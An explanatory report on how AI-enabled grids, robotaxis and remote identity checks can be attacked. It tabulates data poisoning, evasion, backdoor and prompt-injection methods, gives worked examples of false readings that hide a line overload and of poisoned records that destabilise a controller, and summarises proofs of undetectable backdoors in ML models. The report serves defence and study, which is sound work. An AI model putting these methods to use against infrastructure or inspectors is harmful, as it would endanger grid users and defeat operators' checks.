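# Cyber risks to AI-enabled power grids, transport systems and digital identity services

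## Where learned models sit in grids, transport and identity services

Power grids, transport systems and digital identity services run largely on automation. For most of their history, engineers wrote this automation as rules, such as opening a breaker if the current exceeds a set value, keeping one road on red while the crossing road has green, or rejecting a passport whose check digit is wrong. Operators increasingly use software trained on data alongside these rules. Such software now forecasts solar output for control rooms, operates driverless taxis, and compares selfies with passport photographs. It also gives attackers new targets to corrupt, namely its training data, the inputs it reads while in use, and its learned parameters.

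In December 2025, the US and Australian cyber security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, published guidance on AI in industrial control with partner agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They write that machine learning and language models bring "more complex safety and security considerations" than older techniques. How much that matters depends on where the model sits in the system, what it can do without a human, and what an attacker can reach.

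### From the sensor to the control room

In a substation, a sensor measures the temperature of the oil in a large transformer. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and drives equipment by a stored program, starts the cooling fans when the temperature passes a threshold. A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system gathers readings from many substations, raises alarms and carries commands back. An operator in the control room sees the alarm and may shift load to another line. The computers and networks in this chain are operational technology (OT), as opposed to office IT, and a wrong output from them can move equipment and hurt people.

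The usual way to describe the chain is the Purdue model, a 1990s scheme that sorts industrial devices and networks into levels. CISA and ASD's ACSC give examples of AI at each level, some established and some only possible.

Level 0 holds the field devices: sensors, and actuators that open valves or move switches. Engineers use data from these devices to train models or to look for unusual readings. Level 1 holds the local controllers, including PLCs. Some modern controllers run small, pre-trained models that spot local anomalies, balance load or help keep equipment in a known safe state. Level 2 holds SCADA and the screens staff use to supervise a process. Models here scan incoming data for early signs of equipment trouble and alert the operator. Level 3 covers a whole site and includes the historian, a database of past measurements. Models here predict when equipment will need maintenance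 and may recommend actions to operators. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks, where companies use language models and agents to speed up office work and analysts combine OT and IT data to detect intrusions.

According to the agencies, predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, the business network, possibly on data exported from the OT network. This is a description of common practice, not a count of systems. California's grid operator already uses language-model agents for outage planning, which is much closer to operations than "business network" suggests.

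The Purdue model suits a power station or a rail signalling centre better than a driverless taxi, because the taxi carries its sensors, learned model and brakes together. A digital identity service controls no machinery. Its sensor is usually a phone camera, and the phone belongs to the person being verified, who may be the attacker.

### Rules, learned models and agents

Rule-based automation controls a system using explicit logic that engineers wrote. On a PLC, this is often ladder logic, a graphical notation derived from relay wiring diagrams. An engineer can trace by hand what the logic will do for a given input.

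A learned model is software whose behaviour comes from fitting to data. It can be written as a function f(x; θ) that takes an input x, such as a satellite image of cloud, and returns a prediction using θ, a list of stored numbers called parameters. Engineers collect examples, each pairing an input with the right answer, and a training procedure adjusts θ to make the average error over those examples small. Nobody sets the parameters by hand, and a large neural network has millions or billions of them. By contrast, a rule such as "open the breaker if x > X" has a single parameter, X, which an engineer chose for a reason that can be looked up.

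CISA and ASD's ACSC count ladder logic and some safety systems as a kind of AI that does not use machine learning, so a statement that a plant "uses AI" may refer only to a conventional relay program.

Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) keeps power in reserve against forecast errors and breakdowns. Under the older method that NESO describes, staff agreed reserve levels for a season, after which one main requirement varied only by time of day and type of day. Dynamic Reserve Setting, a set of machine-learning models built with the Smith Institute, instead sets levels a day ahead according to system conditions. The models need fresh data every day, whereas the older table needed none once it was agreed. Past data still shaped that table. NESO's *Dynamic Reserve Setting innovation project seeks to reduce balancing costs* explains that the operator has procured reserve using statistics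 on past generation and forecast errors. A patient attacker could therefore, in principle, have corrupted either the table or the models by tampering with the data behind them.

Rule-based systems also have flaws. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages about 90 per cent of the state's load, has relied on a rule-based program to find wrong prices in its real-time market. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes this process as slow and prone to error, and says that some problems could go unnoticed for more than six months. Most of the anomalies came from bad input data to the dispatch software. ERCOT's engineers were building a partly learned detector to improve detection.

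A large language model is a learned model that reads text and generates a response. Its engineers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. An AI agent is software that combines a model, often a language model, with tools, so it can look up records, run other programs and carry out a series of steps.

Any of these can operate at one of three degrees of autonomy. The software may only advise, while a person does the work. It may act after a person approves, as when an engineer confirms a new signal plan it has prepared. Or it may act on its own while people watch the results. The degree depends on how the model is deployed, so an operator can raise it without changing the underlying technique.

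### Grid operators

Forecasting is the most routine use, and the models have only an advisory role in it. By November 2025, Quartz Solar was live in NESO's control room. It combines satellite images with weather data and refines its solar forecast minute by minute, while conventional weather predictions update every few hours. Open Climate Fix, the non-profit that built the tool, reports in *National Energy System Operator adopts AI solar forecasting to save £30m* (2025) that it is 2.8 times as accurate as the earlier tools. Quartz Solar does not switch any equipment, but its forecasts inform work from day-ahead scheduling to real-time control. ERCOT uses comparable tools to forecast the charge left in grid batteries and the demand of large, flexible consumers. These tools average the output of several models, update every hour, and forecast two hours, a day and a week ahead.

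Some forecasts have a more direct effect. The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs a large part of the central US grid, has built a framework that uses machine-learning forecasts of uncertainty to set reserve requirements in its markets, according to *Dynamic reserve data driven and market based uncertainty management for grid operations* (2026). An error in these forecasts can change how much standby power the market buys, even though no model opens a breaker.

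Language models have come closest to the control room in outage handling. Anyone who wants to take a generator or line out of service for maintenance files a request, and the grid operator checks that the rest of the system can cope without it. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which coordinates reliability for much of the western United States, receives more than 500 new generation requests and 200 new transmission requests a day, which take analysts about 40 hours to review. In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan presented a 2025 pilot in which a language-model "co-pilot" would look for anomalies in the requests and suggest next steps.

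By 2026 the tool was in production. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* reports that the tool's agents go through more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night, answer questions about operating procedures with citations, and monitor critical outages as conditions change. Khuhro, who wrote the paper, is an executive at OATI, the company that sells the tool. OATI describes the agents that start work when triggered by an event as "autonomous", but they only perform analysis and send alerts on their own. Human reviewers see the evidence for each recommendation and make the final decision.

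Dispatch, the decision about which plants run and how hard, is still largely human work in Britain. Control-room staff schedule plants from a day ahead to four hours ahead through a mostly manual 47-step analysis, according to NESO's *Volta* page on its Advanced Scheduling Adviser. That £1 million project set out to test whether software could recommend schedules. A sister project aimed to predict demand better in real time, and NESO's *Volta* page on it estimates a saving of about £43 million if the error falls by 50 megawatts. The best-known part of the programme is the Grand Optimiser, a collaboration with Tapestry, an energy project at Alphabet's innovation lab X. NESO's *The Volta programme* lists its deliverables as system designs, a roadmap and a mock-up of the interface. NESO's *Digitalisation Strategy & Action Plan* (2026) includes the scheduling adviser and the optimiser among the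 milestones for the financial years 2027 and 2028.

Switzerland has gone further by letting AI act alone on its national grid, though within a narrow task. Swissgrid, the national transmission operator, buys "control energy" at short notice to keep supply and demand in balance and the grid's frequency at 50 hertz. Its Optimizer began as a decision aid, but operators hardly used it, partly because consulting it took so long. The company brought in interns to raise the usage rate. Between January and May 2025, it put a fully automatic version into operation. According to Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, the software predicts how much control energy the grid will need, selects the cheapest offers and activates them without waiting for approval. Operators keep an overview and check the results regularly. Steiner does not describe any role for the Optimizer in switching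 lines or protecting equipment.

On the consumers' side, National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology* (2026) describes a trial in which software cut the power demand of a cluster of 96 Nvidia processors by more than a third in under a minute.

Who builds the model also matters for security. Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) found in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* that utilities build AI themselves, buy products that contain it, or install devices, such as smart meters, that run it locally. Small utilities often buy AI products and rely on third-party services, so the people best placed to alter a model may work for a supplier rather than the utility. Stewart and colleagues add that, for actions with grave consequences, a utility may need a fallback, which is a simpler automatic or manual mode that the system reverts to when operators do not trust its learned part.

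### Driverless taxis and traffic signals

Driverless taxis are the clearest example of learned software acting alone. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) feed models that identify objects and predict how they will move, and the driving software then steers and brakes. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). A month earlier, it served 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that September, about 51,000 a day, according to state regulator data cited in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

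When Waymo's driving software meets a situation it cannot resolve, it sends a question to a remote worker, whose answer it may use or reject. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 of these workers were on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026. They do not drive the cars, though certain US staff could prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 miles per hour. Waymo told a senator that this had never happened outside training, according to Reuters in *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

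*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that all seven self-driving vehicle companies it questioned use remote helpers and that none would disclose how often. Tesla's remote staff can take over and drive at up to 10 miles per hour. The companies said their software would ignore dangerous advice, yet federal crash investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from a remote worker. The incident shows that an outside input can change what the car does through the remote link. One incident is not enough to calculate a failure rate, and the companies have withheld the numbers needed to do so. Many of the vehicles have a fallback if the link fails, typically to pull over and wait.

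Adaptive traffic signals do not necessarily use learned models. SCOOT, which British engineers developed in the 1970s, is highly autonomous, but it lengthens and shortens green phases using formulas its designers wrote, as vehicles cross its detectors. Learned models are used in cameras that count vehicles in place of wire loops in the road, and in software that proposes signal timings. Google's Green Light, for instance, suggests changes based on driving data, and city engineers decide whether to adopt them. In a standard US signal cabinet, a separate monitor switches the junction to flashing lights if conflicting directions get a green light at the same time.

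### Remote face and document checks

A remote identity check lets someone open a bank account or view a tax record from home. The applicant photographs a passport or driving licence, then their own face. Learned models read the document and check it for signs of forgery. A face matcher converts each face image into a list of numbers, with similar lists for two pictures of the same person. The service accepts the match if the distance between the lists is below a threshold. Lowering the threshold keeps out more impostors but also turns away more genuine applicants. Another model, the liveness check, estimates whether a living person is in front of the camera.

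Identity services also still use fixed rules. Many passports carry a chip with the holder's photograph and a digital signature from the issuing state, which software verifies with ordinary cryptography rather than a learned model. The British government's GOV.UK One Login app can read the chip and then scan the user's face. ID.me, which the US Internal Revenue Service has used to check identities for online tax accounts, offers both an automated selfie check and video calls with a human agent. In such services, the software commonly decides clear cases alone and refers doubtful ones to staff, so staff may never see a fake that scores well.

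### What a threat model states

Security researchers describe an attack by its threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, can reach, knows and can change. For example, an attacker might want a grid operator to hold too little reserve tomorrow evening. They cannot get into the control room, but they can influence readings from a few solar sites. They know that the operator uses a learned forecast, but not its parameters. They can shift the readings only slightly before a plausibility check rejects them.

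Changing any one of these four factors may make an attack trivial or impossible. The attacker's knowledge varies most between published studies. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters, while in a black-box attack they see at most its outputs. White-box results help engineers assess the worst case but are much less useful for judging what an outsider could do. The model's degree of autonomy also matters, because when a model only advises, a person may catch a false forecast before acting on it.

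### The attack families

The formula f(x; θ) helps sort the attacks. Data poisoning changes the training examples that determine θ. An evasion attack changes x while the model is in use. Model manipulation changes θ directly or replaces a component around the model. The other names in the table describe narrower methods, several of which overlap with these. The table's examples illustrate mechanisms, not recorded incidents. A dash means the term, as defined here, does not apply to the sector.

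| Attack family | What the attacker alters | When | Access needed | Grid example | Transport example | Identity example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | The data from which engineers train a model or design a controller | Before use, or at retraining | A way to add or change stored data | False meter histories that make a demand forecast read low | Wrongly labelled road images in a training set | Wrongly labelled face pairs in a training set |
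| Evasion attack | A model's input, so that its output is wrong | During use | Influence over what the model reads | Small changes to readings that hide a fault from a detector | Stickers that make software misread a stop sign | Patterned glasses that shift a face match |
| Spoofing | The signal reaching a sensor or receiver, which accepts a counterfeit as real | During use | Usually a transmitter or light source within range | A false satellite time signal at a substation clock | False satellite positions, or false laser echoes at a lidar | A fake face at the camera (a presentation attack) |
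| Model manipulation | The model itself: its parameters or a supplier's component | Before delivery, at an update, or during use | A supplier's, insider's or intruder's access | An altered forecasting model in a vendor's update | An altered vision model in a fleet update | A substituted face matcher |
| Backdoor | The model, by way of its data or parameters, to add hidden behaviour that needs a trigger | Planted earlier, triggered during use | Access to training or the model, then a way to present the trigger | A detector that stays silent on one chosen pattern of readings | A sign reader that fails on signs with a chosen mark | A matcher that accepts anyone wearing a chosen accessory |
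| False data injection | Several grid measurements together, so that they pass the operator's consistency checks | During use | Control of a set of meters or their data links | An overloaded line that appears lightly loaded | – | – |
| Prompt injection | Text that a language model reads, so that it follows the attacker's instructions | During use | A way to place text where the model will read it | Instructions in the comment field of an outage request | Instructions on a sign in view of a model that reads text | Instructions inside an uploaded document |
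| Presentation attack | What the identity system's camera sees | During the check | The applicant's ordinary access | – | – | A mask, or a replayed video on a screen |
| Video injection attack | The video feed, bypassing the camera | During the check | Control of the device or software that sends the video | – | – | A synthetic face in place of the camera's picture |

Spoofing and evasion, which are easy to confuse, cause errors at different points in a system. When an attacker evades a model by putting a sticker on a stop sign, the camera records the sticker accurately, but the model misinterprets the image. Spoofing with a counterfeit satellite signal makes the receiver produce a false reading before any model is involved, so the attack would work equally well on a receiver attached to a purely rule-based controller.

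A model that updates itself on live data gives attackers a constant opportunity to poison it, while one that staff periodically retrain and validate gives them only occasional openings. Khuhro reports that a panel of grid practitioners opposed blind real-time updates in control rooms over governance and validation concerns.

False data injection can work against a grid that uses no learned models. Its classic target is the calculation grid operators use to combine thousands of imperfect measurements into one estimate of the network's state. That calculation uses equations engineers developed long before control rooms adopted machine learning.

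## What mathematics shows about false data and poisoned controllers

False data injection targets a grid calculation called state estimation. In 2009, three computer scientists proved that an attacker could feed it false readings without changing the result of the error check meant to catch them. Their proof is a baseline for how far an attacker can get against automation that engineers wrote out in full. Later theorems deal with controllers that engineers design from recorded data, and with trained models from a supplier who may be dishonest.

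### False readings that pass the error check

Control-room staff need to know the voltage angle at every substation, which is the timing of its alternating voltage relative to a reference point. Differences in angle drive power along the lines. The meters mostly record other things, such as the power on a line, so software works back from the readings to the angles. In its simplest form, state estimation uses the equation

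z = Hx + e

Here x is the list of n unknown angles, z is the list of m readings, and e is the list of meter errors. H is a table of numbers with one row per meter, and Hx gives the readings that perfect meters would show for the angles x. Engineers calculate H from the grid's wiring and the electrical properties of its lines.

Grids have more meters than unknowns, so the readings overlap. The software picks the estimate x̂ that best fits all the readings, giving more weight to the more accurate meters. It then computes the residual, z − Hx̂, the list of gaps between the actual readings and those the estimate implies. If the residual's length, ‖z − Hx̂‖, exceeds a threshold τ, the software reports bad data. Engineers set τ from the known accuracy of the meters to keep false alarms rare. The test works well on a single broken meter because its reading conflicts with those of its neighbours.

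In *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) considered an attacker who adds a list of errors, a, to the readings. The attacker gives it the form a = Hc, where c is any list of n numbers. The new readings are z + Hc = H(x + c) + e. A grid whose true angles were x + c would have produced exactly these readings, with the same meter errors. The best-fitting estimate therefore moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the residual becomes

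(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

This is the same residual as before the attack, so any threshold τ low enough to flag the false readings would also have flagged the true ones.

A toy grid has a reference substation R and two others, A and B, with a metered line between each pair. The unknowns x₁ and x₂ are the angles at A and B. In suitable units, line A–R carries x₁, line B–R carries x₂ and line A–B carries x₁ − x₂. The true angles are 8 and 3, and the meters have no error. Line A–R therefore carries 8, but it can safely carry only 6, and an attacker wants to hide the overload.

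| Readings | A–R | B–R | A–B | Best-fitting angles | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 8 | 3 | 5 | 8 and 3 | 0 |
| One altered | 5 | 3 | 5 | 6 and 2 | 1.73 |
| Two altered together | 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 and 3 | 0 |

If the attacker lowers only the A–R reading, the three readings become inconsistent. The best fit matches none of them, and the residual exceeds the threshold of 1, which raises an alarm. To avoid the alarm, the attacker chooses c = (−3, 0), which gives Hc = (−3, 0, −3), and lowers the A–B reading by 3 as well. Staff then see consistent readings that show 5 units on a line carrying 8.

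In an extended journal version under the same title, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) proved that an attacker who controls any k meters can always find such a list of errors if k is greater than m − n. In the toy grid m − n is 1, so any two meters are enough. One standard test network has 300 nodes and 1,122 meters, so the attacker would need more than 800 meters for the same guarantee. An attacker who can choose which meters to corrupt needs far fewer, because changing one angle affects only the meters around one node. In simulations on that network, 10 meters were usually enough to shift a chosen angle by a chosen amount.

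Liu and colleagues also showed that an attacker can exploit the margin that the threshold allows for ordinary meter errors. In the toy grid, lowering the A–R reading alone by 1.7 leaves a residual of 0.98, just under the threshold. But the estimated power on the line falls only to about 6.9, so staff can still see that the line is overloaded.

The attacker needs the current version of H, which normally only the control centre has. H changes whenever crews take a line out for maintenance or equipment fails, and errors calculated from an outdated H might trigger the alarm. The attacker must also tamper with meters, many of them inside guarded substations, or alter their readings on the way to the control centre. The theorem also concerns the DC power flow model, a linear approximation of an alternating-current grid. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this model becomes inaccurate for large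 systems, which may limit the attack's effect there, and that experienced operators may notice something wrong.

Some of these obstacles have since shrunk. In *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which researchers inferred H from patterns in past measurements, without any wiring data. They explain that the same geometry holds approximately in the full nonlinear model, as long as the false changes stay small. They expect such attacks to be less effective when the attacker has few past measurements, reaches only some meters, or faces a grid whose behaviour has drifted.

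The attack exploits a formula that engineers derived from circuit laws, so it counts against the idea that rule-based automation is safe because people can read it. The method's openness helps an attacker who has the wiring data, because they can use H to work out exactly which errors will go unnoticed. Li and colleagues add that the classic attack leaves patterns over time that machine-learning detectors can pick up, so a learned model may catch an intruder that the fixed rule misses.

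### Poisoning the records behind a controller

False data injection corrupts readings while the grid is running. An attacker can also tamper earlier with the records engineers use to design a controller. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis*, Digge, Vanelli and colleagues (April 2026) proved that such tampering can make the finished controller unstable whatever design method the engineers use, provided they aim for stability and trust the records.

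Control engineers call the equipment under control the plant. Its state x is a list of quantities, such as temperatures or voltages, and at each time step it changes to a new state x′ according to

x′ = Ax + Bu

where u is the controller's action and the matrices A and B describe the physics. The controller follows the rule u = Kx, so engineers only have to choose K, called the gain. With the controller running, x′ = (A + BK)x. Whether the plant settles depends on the eigenvalues of A + BK, which are the factors by which disturbances of particular shapes grow or shrink at each step. If every eigenvalue has a size below 1, all disturbances die out. If any of them has a size above 1, some disturbances grow.

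Traditionally, engineers estimate A and B first and then derive K. In direct data-driven control, they skip the model and compute K straight from a record of actions and states. In the setting that Digge and colleagues study, neither the engineer nor the attacker knows A or B. The engineer runs an experiment with varied actions and stores the record. Before the engineer computes K from it, the attacker alters the recorded states but leaves the actions alone, because the engineer chose them and might notice a change.

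The altered record describes a fictitious plant with A + δI in place of A. Here I is the identity matrix and δ is a number the attacker picks, so the change adds δ to every eigenvalue. The engineer then finds a K that stabilises the fictitious plant. Each eigenvalue μ of A + δI + BK therefore satisfies |μ| < 1. The real plant runs on A + BK, whose eigenvalues are μ − δ. If |δ| ≥ 2, then

|μ − δ| ≥ |δ| − |μ| > 2 − 1 = 1

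so every disturbance in the real plant grows. The argument does not use the values of A and B or the method of choosing K, which is why the attacker needs to know neither.

A plant with one state variable, x′ = 1.2x + u, illustrates the attack. Without control, its state moves 20 per cent further from zero at each step. An engineer with unaltered data could choose the gain K = −1.2, which brings the state to zero in one step. With δ = 2, the poisoned records make the plant look like x′ = 3.2x + u, so a gain of −3.2 seems ideal. On the real plant, that gain gives x′ = 1.2x − 3.2x = −2x. A disturbance of 1 becomes −2, then 4, then −8, and reaches 1,024 after ten steps.

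The example also shows why the threshold is 2. Any gain between −2.2 and −0.2 stabilises the true plant, while the fictitious one needs a gain between −4.2 and −2.2. The two ranges meet at −2.2 without overlapping, so any gain that appears to stabilise the plant will fail on the true one. With δ = 1.5, the range for the fictitious plant would run from −3.7 to −1.7, and an engineer who picked −2 would get a working controller. Digge and colleagues prove that the ranges always overlap when |δ| is below 2. A smaller shift can still do harm, although the attacker can no longer be certain of it. With δ = 1.5, the seemingly ideal gain of −2.7 gives x′ = −1.5x, which is unstable.

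Digge and colleagues simulated the attack on a standard model of a chemical reactor with four state variables, using a record of 15 time steps and a shift of −2. The design software reported success, but the simulated reactor then diverged. Adding moderate random noise to the measurements did not prevent this, though with heavier noise the attacker needed a larger shift. They cite power grids as a motivation but did not test the attack on a grid model.

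The attack depends on several assumptions, which give engineers ways to prevent or detect it. The attacker needs write access to the stored records, for example through an intrusion into a plant's historian. The plant must be linear and every state variable must be measured, conditions that real equipment rarely meets more than approximately. The false data are also conspicuous. If the state was 1 and the controller did nothing, the next entry should be 1.2, but the poisoned record has 3.2. When the record has to form one continuous history, the gap grows exponentially, and in the simulation it was obvious after a few steps.

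Above all, nobody in this setting compares the records with physical knowledge of the plant. Many plants settle without control. By the same inequality, a shift of 2 or more makes any such plant look unstable, which should surprise an engineer who has watched it run for years.

Digge and colleagues see the older modelling step as a natural place to catch such inconsistencies. It catches them only if someone checks, because an engineer who fitted A and B to the poisoned records would also get the fictitious plant. The design is vulnerable because it relies on stored data, as did the reserve table that Britain's grid operator used before it had machine-learning models.

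### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

A supplier who trains a model has more power than an intruder who edits records, so a careful buyer would want to inspect the model for hidden behaviour before installing it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that this inspection cannot succeed for some models.

Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it tell any customer which few digits of an application to change so that the model approves the loan. All other applications get normal answers, so the model does well when the bank tests its accuracy. They call this backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient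 if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

Their first construction works for any model but assumes that the inspector can only submit inputs and see the answers. It uses digital signatures, which also protect the chip in a passport. The supplier adds a routine that checks whether one part of the input is a valid signature for the rest and, if so, overrides the model's answer. Only the holder of the secret key can produce a valid signature, so testing will almost never find one. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. An inspector who can read the model's code might still notice the added routine.

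The second construction withstands inspection by someone who has every parameter and all the training data. It applies only to certain simple networks with one hidden layer, whose first set of parameters is meant to be random. The supplier runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data, but replaces the random numbers with numbers that look random and contain a hidden pattern. For one type of network, finding the pattern would mean solving lattice problems of the kind that underlie post-quantum encryption. For another, it would mean solving sparse principal component analysis, the task of spotting a faint pattern that involves only a few of many noisy variables. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard because nobody has found an efficient way to solve them, but this is unproven, and the guarantee would fail if someone found one.

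Two groups have brought the result closer to practice. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the lattice-based version with ordinary numerical software and found no evidence in statistical tests that its models differed from clean ones. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extended the guarantee to pre-trained image classifiers with many layers, again assuming that sparse principal component analysis is hard.

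An undetectable backdoor is a threat only if its key lets the holder do something that others can't. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that the lattice-based backdoor of 2022 gives no such advantage, because an outsider without the key can efficiently find altered inputs that fool the model at least as well. A buyer of such a model should worry about ordinary evasion attacks before the supplier's key.

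Bogdanov and colleagues then built a backdoor whose key lets its owner change any input drastically while the model's output hardly moves. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can do this efficiently. The backdoored and clean models are so close statistically that even unlimited computing power would barely help an inspector tell them apart. A similar backdoor would be troubling in a face matcher, which accepts two pictures when their lists of numbers are close. The demonstration used pictures of ankle boots rather than faces. The theorem applies to networks whose first layer is fixed, random and compresses the input, and whose later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much.

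An attacker who can only tamper with training data is in a weaker position, as Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. If the attacker teaches a model a secret trigger rule purely through the labels on poisoned examples, the training procedure has learned the rule from those examples. A defender who has the model and as many labelled examples can therefore run the same procedure and obtain a working copy of the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker's own training fails as well. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no set-up in which the attack worked but the defender could not recover the rule.

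The defender still needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, which usually come from deliberate attack exercises or incident investigations. The theorem therefore helps most after someone has found the first triggers. It also suggests that buyers should direct their suspicion at the supplier, because hiding a backdoor with cryptographic strength requires control of the training process or the parameters. Someone who only slips false labels into a data set lacks that control.

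### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Even if inspection cannot find a backdoor, a buyer may still be able to make it useless. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to hand-washing, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, they prove that the approach works for some kinds of task.

The paper illustrates the idea with a program that adds and subtracts numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15 per cent of inputs. If the program works modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, a user who wants 20 + 30 can draw a random number, such as 41, and ask for 20 + 41, which is 61, and 30 − 41, which is 89 after wrapping around. The user then asks the program to add 61 and 89, which gives 150, or 50 modulo 100. The user never asked for 20 + 30, so an error at that input would not affect the result. Each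 run makes three requests and goes wrong at most about 45 per cent of the time, so the most common answer over many runs is almost certainly right.

When a trained model's correct answers follow a nearly straight-line relationship, the defence estimates the correct answer for an input by querying the model at two random points on a line through that input and extrapolating from the results. It repeats this with new points and takes the median of the estimates. It never queries the model at the input itself, where an attacker may have corrupted it.

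The method works only if the task has the right mathematical structure. Goldwasser and colleagues cover tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a function made up of a few strong periodic components, and they assume the inputs follow a known distribution. The basic linear version also magnifies errors. With 100 input variables, the model must be about 2,000 times as accurate on typical inputs as the answer the user wants to guarantee. A demand forecast might be roughly linear over a narrow range of conditions, but there is no similar reason to expect face matching to be.

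In the 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues considered more general remedies and found a weakness in each. Further training may not remove a backdoor, because a supplier can build the signature version to survive it. Averaging the model's answers over slightly altered copies of an input works only if the buyer knows how large a change the attacker will make. A buyer could also supply the random numbers and demand a mathematical proof that the supplier ran the agreed training procedure. That would block the version that tampers with randomness, but it suits buyers who only rent computing power, because a utility that buys a finished product usually has no agreed procedure to check.

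### Applying the theorems to real infrastructure

A proof can rule out a whole class of defences, which no experiment can do. If ten scanners miss a backdoor in a test, an eleventh might still find it. The 2022 theorem rules out every efficient scanner for the models it covers, as long as its cryptographic assumptions hold. Liu and colleagues' result likewise means that fine-tuning the residual threshold is wasted effort, and that a grid operator's money is better spent on securing meters. In the toy grid, securing any two of the three meters would leave the attacker no undetectable change.

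Whether the assumptions hold depends on the site. An auditor can check who can write to a data historian, how widely the current wiring data circulate, and whether engineers test a new controller at low power before relying on it. The answers will differ between a national grid operator and a small utility. The theorems don't provide these answers or the probability that someone will attempt an attack.

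The equations also do not model physical damage. A false estimate causes harm only when staff or software act on it. An unstable controller pushes equipment towards its limits, where the linear model no longer applies and a protective relay may disconnect the equipment. Disconnection could prevent damage but still leave customers without power.

None of these proofs shows whether learned systems are harder to secure than rule-based ones. False data injection works against a formula rather than a learned model, and poisoned records mislead anyone who uses them to design a controller. Only the hidden pattern in a network's random numbers depends on a feature specific to learned models, which is that they have parameters for which an inspector has no reason to expect any particular value.

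## Arguments from design: how learned systems differ from rule-based ones

Security engineers who think learned systems are harder to secure than rule-based automation usually argue from design. They point out, for example, that nobody can read a neural network line by line as they could a relay program. Engineers can use such arguments to show that a weakness exists and explain its cause, but not to show how often attackers would succeed. It is also easy to apply these arguments to the new system while forgetting the faults of the old one.

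### A relay and a learned controller

When a large power station fails, the remaining generators slow down and the grid's frequency drops. If it drops too far, more generators disconnect to avoid damage and the grid can collapse. Under-frequency load shedding cuts off some customers to stop the fall. *AC-aware Optimization Framework for Under-Frequency Load Shedding* (2025) describes the conventional scheme, in which relays around the network each disconnect a preset share of load when the frequency falls below a preset threshold, usually in several stages. On a grid that normally runs at 60 hertz, one stage might disconnect 5 per cent of the load when the frequency falls below 59.5 hertz.

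In *Data-driven Under Frequency Load Shedding Using Reinforcement Learning*, Justin and Paternain (2024) simulated a learned alternative on a standard test grid with 68 nodes. Their controller reads 136 numbers that describe the power flowing from generators and to customers. For each of the seven largest loads, it decides whether to disconnect 5 per cent. A second learned model then predicts whether the frequency would stay between 59.5 and 60.5 hertz through a set of possible line faults. If it predicts otherwise, the controller sheds more load, for up to four rounds.

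Justin and Paternain trained the controller by reinforcement learning, in which a training procedure tries actions and adjusts the controller's parameters to favour actions that score higher. The score rose when the grid became safe and fell as the controller cut more load. The best version made about 92 per cent of the unsafe test cases safe. The comparison with a relay is imperfect because this controller acts on faults that might happen, while a relay responds to a frequency it has measured.

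### Checking every case

The relay has one input, frequency. If it measures to a hundredth of a hertz between 57 and 61 hertz, there are 401 possible readings, and an engineer can test them all. The learned controller has 136 inputs. Even if each could take only ten values, there would be 10¹³⁶ combinations, far too many to test.

Testing therefore covers a tiny sample. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, contrast this with formal verification, which tries to prove that a network f behaves correctly for every input in a chosen set X. In symbols, the aim is to prove

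for all x in X, ψ(f(x))

where ψ is the property that the output must have. For the load-shedding controller, X might contain every combination of measurements that indicates a severe shortage, and ψ might be "disconnect at least 10 per cent of the load".

Neural networks are hard to verify because of how their units work. In a common design, each unit outputs zero if its input is negative (off) and passes the input on unchanged if it is positive (on). For any given pattern of on and off units, the network reduces to linear arithmetic. But a network with 300 units, like those in one well-known set for aircraft collision avoidance, has up to 2³⁰⁰ such patterns, or about 10⁹⁰. Verifying these networks is NP-complete, so in the worst case the time needed by every known method can grow exponentially with the network's size.

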